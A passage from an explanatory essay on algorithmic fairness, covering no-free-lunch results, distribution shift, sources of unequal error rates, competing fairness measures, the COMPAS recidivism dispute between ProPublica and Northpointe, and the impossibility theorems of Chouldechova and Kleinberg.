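Now suppose that the features fully determine every outcome and that all the records are correct. A lender with three yes-or-no features has eight kinds of applicant. If its records cover only six of them, four rules fit the records perfectly, because each of the other two kinds might either repay or default. Whatever the lender predicts for those two kinds, it will be right about both under one rule, right about one under two rules, and wrong about both under the remaining rule. If all four rules are equally likely, its predictions for those two kinds will be wrong half the time on average.

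This is a small case of a no-free-lunch theorem, a type of result David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Suppose there are finitely many kinds of case, the true rule gives each kind one of two labels without noise, and every such rule is equally likely to be true. Then every learning procedure has an expected error rate of one half on the kinds missing from its training data. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that for every situation in which a procedure does well, there is an inverted one in which it does badly.

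Testing doesn't avoid the problem. A lender might choose between two models by checking which better predicts held-back records, but that is itself a learning procedure, so the No Free Lunch theorem applies to it too. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that scientists' preference for such tests must correspond to an assumption about which rules are likely to be true.

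The No Free Lunch theorem assumes that all rules are equally likely, which is a very strong condition. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if it held, hardly any data would contain a pattern. The chance that a computer program could describe the labels in at least 20 fewer bits than a plain list would be at most 1 in 524,288. Real data are usually full of patterns, and a preference for simple rules can be enough to learn simple ones. Learning can therefore work in practice despite the theorem, but a lender's success with unfamiliar applicants depends on its assumptions as well as its records. The assumption that people with similar incomes carry similar risks is often reasonable, but even perfect records of past borrowers can't prove it for applicants they don't cover.

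### When the cases change

A rule that was accurate for past applicants can also become less accurate when the mix of applicants changes, which is one form of distribution shift. When the lender with one feature lent to everyone, it was right about 95% of applicants with no missed payments and 70% of those with one, or 85% overall. If the share with a missed payment rises from 40% to 80%, its accuracy falls to 75%, even though the rule and the risk in each group are unchanged.

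The same features can also come to indicate a different risk. Suppose a model correctly learned that a certain kind of factory worker has an 8% chance of default, and then the industry collapses and the risk rises to 20%. A lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 1/6 would want to reject these applicants, but the model still scores them at 8% and approves them. Cleaning the old records won't help, because they were accurate. If the model predicts default within two years, the lender also has to wait up to two years for complete data on the new risk.

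Researchers' tests can miss this problem. Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children from one cohort, with outcomes measured at the same time, and warn that predictions for later years could be less accurate. The Dutch competition also tested its models on births from the same three years as the training data.

### Why one group gets more errors than another

Good overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in one group, as it did with Microsoft's face program. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained a model on clinical notes about 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. Among cancer patients, its error rate ranged from 12% in one ethnic group to 30% in another. White patients made up 71% of the data but didn't have the lowest error rate overall, so a group's size can't fully explain its error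 rate.

To find out what would reduce such gaps, Chen and colleagues split each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise (N) is the group's irreducible error. Bias (B) here has a narrow technical meaning, the error that comes from a kind of model that can't fit the group's pattern, however many samples it learns from. Variance (V) is the error that comes from the luck of which cases were in the training data. For two groups, 0 and 1, the gap in error is

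|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

Suppose the squared error is 0.20 in one group (0.15 noise, 0.01 bias and 0.04 variance) and 0.12 in the other (0.10 noise, 0.01 bias and 0.01 variance). More records from the first group would reduce its variance and could close 0.03 of the 0.08 gap. The remaining 0.05 is a difference in noise, which extra records will not remove. To reduce it, the developers would need new features that are informative about the first group. If the gap came from bias, they would need a more flexible model.

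Chen and colleagues tried this on census data, predicting which people earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave gaps of about four percentage points in false negative rates and about eight in false positive rates. The model also missed 41% of high-earning women in managerial jobs, compared with 16% of high-earning men in those jobs. They suggest that more detailed job categories might help. In a third experiment, on book reviews, they found that more reviews of books by the less represented sex might remove the gap.

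This is more useful than a general instruction to collect more data, but noise is hard to measure when there are many features. For men in the census data, one method gave a range of 10% to 19%. The split also assumes the labels are correct, so it wouldn't have revealed that the hospital in Obermeyer's study was predicting costs when it cared about illness.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, a model can have equal expected errors for both only if it uses additional information or is less accurate than the best possible rule for at least one group.

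### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves three theorems about where unequal errors come from, and the sources correspond closely to noise, variance and bias. The first covers noise. Suppose group b makes up a share p of the population and even the best possible rule has an error rate of e in that group. If r is the error rate among everyone else divided by the error rate in group b, then the overall error rate of any rule is at least

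- re if r is at most 1, and
- (1 − p)re if r is greater than 1.

Suppose group b contains 300 of 1,000 people and has an irreducible error of 20%, while the features fully determine the outcome for the other 700. The best rule makes 60 mistakes, all in group b, for an overall error rate of 6%. Equal error rates (r = 1) require an overall rate of at least 20%, which developers can reach only by making the system wrong about 140 of the other 700 people. This raises the total from 60 mistakes to 200 without helping anyone in group b.

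The arithmetic is right, but Than's interpretation that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair" is too strong. If both groups had an irreducible error of 20%, the most accurate rule would already have equal error rates, so equality would not reduce accuracy. If group b's irreducible error were 1% and everyone else's were zero, equalizing the error rates would raise the overall error rate by less than one percentage point. The theorem also takes the features as fixed, though a new feature could reduce both group b's errors and the gap between groups. People can also reject equal error rates as the test of fairness, since it conflicts with some other tests.

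Than's third theorem has the same formula, but e is now the lowest error rate in group b that the permitted kind of model can achieve. Suppose a lender allows only rules that approve everyone above some income, and in one group people with middle incomes repay while the richest and poorest default. No single income cut-off will fit that group, however good the data are. Approving only people between two cut-offs would fit it perfectly, so this limit comes from a programming choice that the lender can change.

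The second theorem is the most relevant to the guarantee claim because it concerns noise-free data and a situation in which some rule is right about everyone. Than again divides the error rate outside group b by the rate inside it, but replaces the inside rate with a constant c, between 0 and 1, whenever that rate is lower than c. Than proves that, for any learning procedure and any number of records, there is a situation in which this ratio is on average at least 1/4. Than concludes that learning from limited data makes some inequality unavoidable.

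This conclusion doesn't follow from the bound. Equal error rates of at least c give a ratio of 1, which is greater than 1/4. If c is at most one half, a program that ignored its data and tossed a coin for every applicant would also satisfy the theorem, because it would have an error rate of one half for both groups and so a ratio of 1.

The proof supports a different conclusion, because it is a no-free-lunch argument about the accuracy of predictions for people outside group b. Than divides these people into at least twice as many kinds as there are records, and labels each kind by tossing a coin. At least half of the kinds are then missing from the records, and any program will be wrong about half of those on average, so the error rate outside group b is at least 1/4. Than gets the bound on the ratio by dividing this rate by a number no greater than 1, which can't make it smaller.

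The example still counts against the claim that good data and good programming guarantee accuracy and fairness. Everyone in group b has the same label, so an ordinary program would quickly learn to be right about them while remaining wrong about at least a quarter of everyone else. Error rates can therefore be very unequal even when the records are flawless. Than attributes the disparity to small groups being harder to learn about, but the proof works for any size of group b, so the badly served people could be 99% of the population.

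Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. This result depends on letting c shrink slowly as the number of records grows. But c appears only in the formula for measuring inequality and doesn't constrain the program. In Than's example, the overall error rate is at least (1 − p)/4 for any value of c, so changing c can't change how many records a program needs.

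## How fairness is measured

Equal error rates, the test of fairness in Than's theorems, are one of several measures in use. Anyone can calculate most of the others from a table that sorts people by what the system predicted and what then happened:

| | Outcome is false | Outcome is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System flags the person | False positive (FP) | True positive (TP) |
| System doesn't flag the person | True negative (TN) | False negative (FN) |

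To check a system for bias, an auditor fills in one table for each group and compares a rate between them.

| Measure | Rate that must be equal across groups | Complaint it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | "You flag more people from my group." |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | "You flag more of the people from my group who did nothing wrong." |
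| Equal false negative rates | FN / (FN + TP) | "You miss more of the people from my group who need help," or "You let off more of the guilty people from the other group." |
| Equalised odds | Both of the error rates above | "Your mistakes fall differently on my group." |
| Equal precision | TP / (TP + FP) | "When you flag someone from my group, you are more often wrong." |

Let Ŷ be 1 if the system flags someone, Y be 1 if the outcome is true, and A be the person's group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define equalised odds as

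P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalised odds requires that, among people with the same outcome, the chance of being flagged does not depend on group. A perfect predictor always meets this requirement, because it flags everyone who has the predicted outcome and no one else. But if the outcome is more common in one group than another, the predictor flags the groups at different rates and so fails demographic parity.

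Demographic parity also does not restrict which members of a group a system selects. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) warn in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a company could deliberately choose the wrong ones. A lender might approve 30% of each group, picking the safest applicants from one and the riskiest from the other, then cite the second group's defaults as a reason to avoid lending to it.

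An auditor can check statistical parity without knowing anyone's true outcome, whereas equalised odds requires reliable data on outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say this is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity. Neither measure ensures that a system is useful. In their example, a bank satisfies both measures by preselecting, in each age group, 30% of the mortgage applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not. This is no better than a lottery at identifying who will repay.

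Many systems produce a score instead of a flag. Calibration by group requires that a score S mean the same thing in each group:

One measure of fairness requires that people with the same score be equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whichever of two groups they belong to. Formally, P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) for every score s, where Y = 1 means the outcome occurs, S is the score, and A is the group.

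A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the predicted outcome at the same rate in each group. If the score is itself a probability, that rate must also equal the score. Calibration addresses the complaint that a score overstates the risk for one group, but it does not guarantee equal precision, which is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome. Suppose a lender flags everyone with a default risk of 60% or 80%, and both scores are accurate in both groups. If the flagged people in one group are split evenly between the two scores, 70% of them will default. If the flagged people in the other group all score 60%, only 60% will.

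### The COMPAS scores in Broward County

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gives scores from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black people.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* opens with two defendants in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, briefly took a child's bicycle and scooter and received a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted some tools and received a 3. Two years later, Borden faced no new charges, while Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

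Two cases can't establish a pattern, so ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. It counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and it treated both medium and high scores as flags. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

| | Black, did not reoffend | Black, reoffended | White, did not reoffend | White, reoffended |
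| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium or high score | 805 | 1,369 | 349 | 505 |
| Low score | 990 | 532 | 1,139 | 461 |

The measures follow from them:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

COMPAS is therefore far from demographic parity and equalised odds, but fairly close to equal precision. ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

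### How both sides could be right

Northpointe rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, which is the test of equal precision.

COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and 349 white ones, and the two sides divided these numbers by different totals. ProPublica divided each number by everyone in that group who did not reoffend, and got 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Dividing instead by everyone in the group whom COMPAS flagged gives 37% for Black defendants and a slightly higher 41% for white defendants.

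The measure that seems natural depends on a person's role. A judge sees the score first and wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, so precision is the obvious measure to check. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity was starker when it counted only high scores. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) tried both cut-offs on a slightly smaller set of the same defendants. Counting only high scores reduced the false positive rate from 42% to 14% for Black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 9, but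 the ratio between the two groups' rates rose from about two to about three.

Part of ProPublica's reply was mistaken. It had calculated a likelihood ratio, the share of reoffenders flagged with a higher score divided by the share of non-reoffenders flagged. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, which ProPublica took to mean that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant. In its own data, however, 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change the odds of reoffending, and the two groups started from different odds. A flag raised the odds from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants.

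The two sides also disagreed about a regression in which ProPublica compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later outcome. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Flores and colleagues thought it odd to explain a score by something that happened afterwards. That isn't a mistake in itself, because false positive rates also compare people by their later outcomes. A greater weakness is that the regression left out other factors COMPAS uses, such as education and employment, which could explain some of the gap.

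Flores and colleagues instead tested calibration, the accepted standard for bias in educational and psychological testing. In the low band, 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium band and 73% and 75% in the high band. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues looked at individual scores and found, for example, that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. Some of the difference in precision therefore comes from the mix of scores, since 46% of flagged Black defendants in Flores and colleagues' data were in the high band, compared with 32% of flagged white defendants.

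A score can be calibrated for one characteristic but not another. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

Flores and colleagues raised the more basic objection that Northpointe had designed the reoffending scores for people on probation or parole, not people awaiting trial. If so, ProPublica tested the program on the wrong population, but Broward County was also using it on that population. ProPublica had chosen these defendants because the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

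ProPublica's data also had faults. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a sample of 400. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important error in how ProPublica had put together the two-year data. Such errors can affect some measures and not others. If a dataset contains too many reoffenders, for instance, its base rates and precision will be too high, but its false positive rates won't change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend.

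The main disagreement is still over whether a fair score should have equal error rates across groups or mean the same thing for each group. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four groups of scholars independently concluded that a score can't do both when the groups have different rates of rearrest. Nathan Srebro, one of the scholars, preferred equal error rates, because otherwise one group is "paying the price for the uncertainty". Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought it hard to call a score fair if a 7 meant different things for Black and white defendants, but they didn't think this excused the unequal errors.

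Both sides also measured reoffending by rearrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods can distort this measure. Some of the white defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives may therefore have reoffended without being caught. If auditors could count crimes instead of arrests, every figure in the table of measures except the share flagged might change.

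### Leaving out the protected characteristic

Other definitions of fairness don't compare rates between groups. In the simplest, a system is fair if it doesn't use the protected characteristic. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls this fairness through unawareness. Any prediction of the form Ŷ = f(X) satisfies it, where X stands for all of a person's other features.

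One test of fairness is whether a system excludes protected traits such as race from its inputs. A system that passes doesn't mark anyone down for race, at least in the literal sense. COMPAS passes for race, since none of Northpointe's 137 questions is about race. Some of them do ask whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take drugs. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, told ProPublica that it was difficult to avoid questions correlated with race, such as those about poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out would make the score less accurate.

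The main objection is that other features act as proxies, as they did when group membership was deleted from the lender's data. Ignoring a characteristic can also create a disparity, as when risk scores overstate the danger women pose because they ignore sex. In an insurance example from Kusner and colleagues, described below, ignoring race does the same.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed that a fair system treats similar people similarly. Somebody first has to specify a distance d(x, y) between every two people x and y, which says how different they are for the purpose of the decision. The system M then gives each person a probability of each possible decision, and it is fair if

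D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, one natural choice of D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the first has a 60% chance of a loan, the second must have a chance between 50% and 70%.

Ordinary credit thresholds break this rule. A lender that refuses anyone with a default risk above 1/6 will always accept an applicant whose risk is 16% and always refuse one whose risk is 17%. Their chances of a loan differ by 100 percentage points, although their risks are almost the same. To comply, the lender would have to lower the chance of a loan gradually as the risk rises and draw lots for the applicants in the middle, so that similar applicants would get different answers only by chance.

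A lender can pursue any goal as long as it follows the rule. Dwork and colleagues show that the lender can find the most profitable fair system by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints. A system can follow the rule and still be bad, since refusing everybody would satisfy it. The rule also does little for people whom the chosen distance places far apart, because it compares only similar people, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes.

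It is hard to decide which people count as similar. Suppose an employer's applicants average 60 on a skills test in one group and 70 in another. If the distance d between two applicants depends on raw scores, the employer may treat an applicant with 60 from the first group differently from an applicant with 70 from the second. If the test understates the first group's skill by ten points, these two applicants are equally skilled and the distance between them should be zero. The formula works with either distance, so it can't resolve the moral disagreement about the test, which becomes a disagreement about how to define d.

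Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the distance is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Making it public would at least stop a lender from choosing its own definition of similarity in private. They also allow the distance to be adjusted, citing some American colleges that add points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores.

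Agreeing on the distances could take a lot of work, because 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes having a panel of experts rate a small sample of pairs, but states that methods based on a sample cannot guarantee the original rule for everyone and can offer only a weaker guarantee.

### Changing someone's race in a causal model

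Kusner and colleagues define a decision as fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. To work out what would have happened, they need a causal model, a set of equations that describe how a person's features arise from their group A and from background factors U that nobody observes directly. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features x and group a,

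P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. Here A←a′ means setting the person's group to a′ and letting the equations change whatever depends on it.

In their insurance example, a company wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one group like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents.

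To put numbers on this, suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to the group. A member of the group has a liking of 5. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background factor from what is known. This driver's aggression must be 3.
2. Change the driver's group in the model.
3. Recalculate the features. The driver's liking for red would now be 3.

If the company sets its prices by liking for red alone, they are unfair because a driver's price changes with the driver's group. If it first subtracts 2 from the liking-for-red score of each member of the group, the driver pays for an aggression of 3 whichever group the driver belongs to. The company has to use the protected characteristic to be fair, because it would overcharge the group if it ignored it.

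Lending is harder. Suppose prejudiced employers won't hire a qualified Black applicant, who is therefore more likely to default on a loan. In the model, race is a cause of the default. Kusner and colleagues would base the decision on things race didn't cause, such as the applicant's qualifications as measured in the model. This stops the lender from adding to the employers' injustice, but the applicant still has no wages and might end up with a debt they can't repay. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that let some effects of race count, but somebody has to decide which ones.

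The main objection is that it isn't clear what changing someone's race means. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that users of the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. In the résumé audits of language models, researchers changed a candidate's name and kept the same schools and jobs, which tests how a model responds to a sign of race. Changing someone's race from birth might also change their neighbourhood, their school and how the police treated them. Kusner and colleagues say that if race is protected, the mother's race should be too, so her race would also have to change. After enough of these changes, it is doubtful that the person being described is still the same person.

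Observation can't confirm the equations either, because nobody can see how the same applicant would have turned out as a member of a different group. Kusner and colleagues call the equations a strong assumption. If the insurer is wrong about why the group likes red cars, it will subtract the wrong amount, but its prices will still look counterfactually fair in its own model.

Researchers also disagree about how much the causal modeling adds. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any counterfactually fair system has demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any system with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Ricardo Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, disputed the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

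In simple models, counterfactual fairness leads to demographic parity. If the background factors have the same distribution in every group and the prediction depends only on them, each group will get the same share of favourable decisions. By that reasoning, COMPAS, which flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones, could not be counterfactually fair in such a model. But demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness without the modification. A lender that accepted the careful half of one group and the careless half of the other would have demographic parity, yet every applicant would have got the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group.

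### What the measures leave out

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Part of the reason is that an error rate counts mistakes without weighing them. In Chouldechova's simplest sentencing model, flagged defendants get a long penalty and everyone else gets a short one. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is

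(long penalty − short penalty) × (difference in false positive rates).

In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate is about 21 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. If a flag adds a year in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than white defendants who would not have. If it adds one phone call from a probation officer, the same difference in error rates hardly matters. If officials use the score to offer help, the people it wrongly flags may be better off. Missing a reoffender also does harm, and Chouldechova cites estimates that it is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

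Using these measures also assumes that there should be a score, and some critics of pretrial scoring reject that assumption. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that courts could consider replacing money bail with alternatives such as electronic monitoring, so that fewer people would be jailed because of a prediction. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2019) would judge criminal justice algorithms by their long-term effects on racial stratification instead of by abstract definitions of fairness.

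The measures also do not measure whether someone can challenge a score. ProPublica reported that defendants' lawyers usually received the results but rarely the calculations behind them. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, agreed to a plea deal in which the prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail. After seeing Zilly's COMPAS results, which he called "about as bad as it could be", the judge threw out the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. On appeal, Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally if he had not had the score.

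## Why fairness measures conflict

The dispute over COMPAS was about whether a high-risk flag should be equally reliable in each group or whether the groups should have equal error rates. Chouldechova proved that a system usually can't meet both standards when the groups' base rates differ. The proof uses only the table of true and false positives and negatives.

Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. The outcome is true for pN of them, and the system flags all of these except the share it misses, so the number of correct flags is

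TP = pN × (1 − false negative rate).

Precision is TP/(TP + FP), which rearranges to give the number of wrong flags:

FP = TP × (1 − precision)/precision.

The outcome is false for the other (1 − p)N people. Dividing FP by that number gives

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − false negative rate).

This equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any system and any group. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only p/(1 − p) can differ between them. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate, unless precision is 100%, meaning the system never flags anyone wrongly.

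Suppose a program flags defendants who seem likely to reoffend. Groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and the base rate of reoffending is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The table shows the results for group B if the program matches group A's precision and if it matches group A's error rates instead.

| | Group A | Group B with equal precision | Group B with equal error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
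| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 | 240 |
| Precision | 70% | 70% | 37% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% | 30% |

If the program is equally precise for both groups, people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Equalising the error rates instead makes 70% of flags correct in group A but only 37% in group B. The developers could also equalise precision and false positive rates and let the false negative rates differ, but to lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5% at the same precision, the program would have to miss 82.5% of group A's reoffenders.

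Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates too. If both groups have the same error rates, the difference between the shares flagged is

(difference in base rates) × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate).

In the example, the program flags 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a difference of 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often, as a lottery would. Bargh and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend checking for unequal base rates before relying on demographic parity.

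The conflict can be mild when the groups' base rates are close or the predictions are very accurate. If group B's base rate were 45% instead of 20%, equal precision would give it a false positive rate of 24.5%, not far below group A's 30%. With the original base rates but a precision of 99% and a false negative rate of 1%, the false positive rates would be 1% for group A and 0.25% for group B. But at the base rates of the COMPAS defendants, equal precision and equal false negative rates would leave Black defendants with a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants.

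### The same conflict for scores

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by reporting a probability instead of a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't help. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in each group.
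- People for whom the outcome is false have the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

The main step of the proof is short. If ten people have a calibrated score of 0.3, three of them will reoffend, and their scores add up to 3. In the same way, all the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who will reoffend. Let y be the average score of people who will reoffend and x the average score of people who won't. Then

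(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. In group A, x must equal 1 − y, and in group B, x must equal (1 − y)/4. If reoffenders average 0.6 in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 0.4 in group A and 0.1 in group B. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

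When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but a useful score won't necessarily do so. A program could then always meet them by giving everybody the base rate as their score, but those scores wouldn't help a judge distinguish one defendant from another. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, then either the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect.

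### What flawless data would change

Neither proof depends on mistakes in the records or the code. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the exact share of people who have the outcome is known for each combination of features. A lender with this information could learn nothing more from past loans, but the theorem would still apply. It also applies to human experts who assign probabilities.

Correcting the data can help if the difference in base rates was an error. Suppose wrongful arrests had inflated group A's recorded base rate to 50%, when only 20% of its members reoffended. With correct records, the program could have equal precision and equal error rates. But corrections can also widen the gap between base rates, for instance by showing that group B's true rate is 10%. Informative new features could bring predictions closer to perfect, but even thousands of features left most of the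 variation in outcomes such as children's school grades unexplained.

If a fair system has to satisfy all these measures, unbiased data and neutral code don't guarantee fairness. Someone who believes they do could answer that fairness requires only one of the measures. That person would then need an argument for which one, and philosophers and statisticians have offered several such arguments.

### People, coins and rooms

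In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the measures aren't requirements of fairness. He imagines giving people coins at random and then sending them at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program uses the label as the person's score and predicts that they will get heads if the score is above 0.5.

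Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
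| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The program ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact about each person, and no other method would be more accurate on average. Hedden thinks the program is obviously fair. Yet it fails demographic parity, equalised odds and equal precision, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden examines eleven measures, and calibration is the only one the program can't fail. If the other ten aren't requirements of fairness, the impossibility theorems don't show that every system must be unfair to someone.

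One objection is that race and sex aren't like rooms. Being in room A has no effect on anyone's coin, while being Black in the United States can affect where someone lives, what they earn and how often police stop them. Hedden accepts this, but replies that a single fair case is enough to prove that a measure isn't necessary for fairness. The reply works against anyone who demands equal error rates between every two groups, but not against someone who demands them only between groups whose members have been treated unequally, because the coin example contains no such groups.

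Coins also differ from people in that a coin's label gives that particular coin's chance of landing heads, while a defendant's score is based on how other people with similar records behaved. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

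A lender can use calibrated scores to discriminate on purpose, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show with an example like the following. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 1/6. In a district called East, half of the applicants have a 10% risk and half have a 30% risk, but the lender looks only at the address and gives everyone there a score of 20%. If Black and white applicants in East default at the same rate, the score is calibrated by race. The lender still refuses every applicant in East, including the half who would qualify on their own records. If most of its Black applicants live there, it shuts most of them out. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Hedden says only that calibration may be necessary for fairness and probably isn't sufficient.

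Fairness may not even require calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an objection by the philosopher Lily Hu, who points out that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose half of the men and half of the women with a score of 50% reoffend, but 70% of the younger people with that score do and only 30% of the older ones. The score then means the same thing for both sexes but not for all ages. Hu argues that only a perfectly accurate score could be calibrated for every group.

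Calibration can also conflict with a rule against using protected characteristics. Hedden changes the example so that the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and coins in room B have a 30% chance. The program can then be calibrated for each room only if it uses people's rooms to predict their results. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than give up calibration.

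### What to believe and what to do

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman thinks Northpointe and ProPublica were answering different questions. In her view, equal precision matters for what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score. But complaints of unfairness are usually about how people act, and a belief about risk doesn't settle how to treat someone. That also depends on how bad it would be to detain a harmless person or release a dangerous one.

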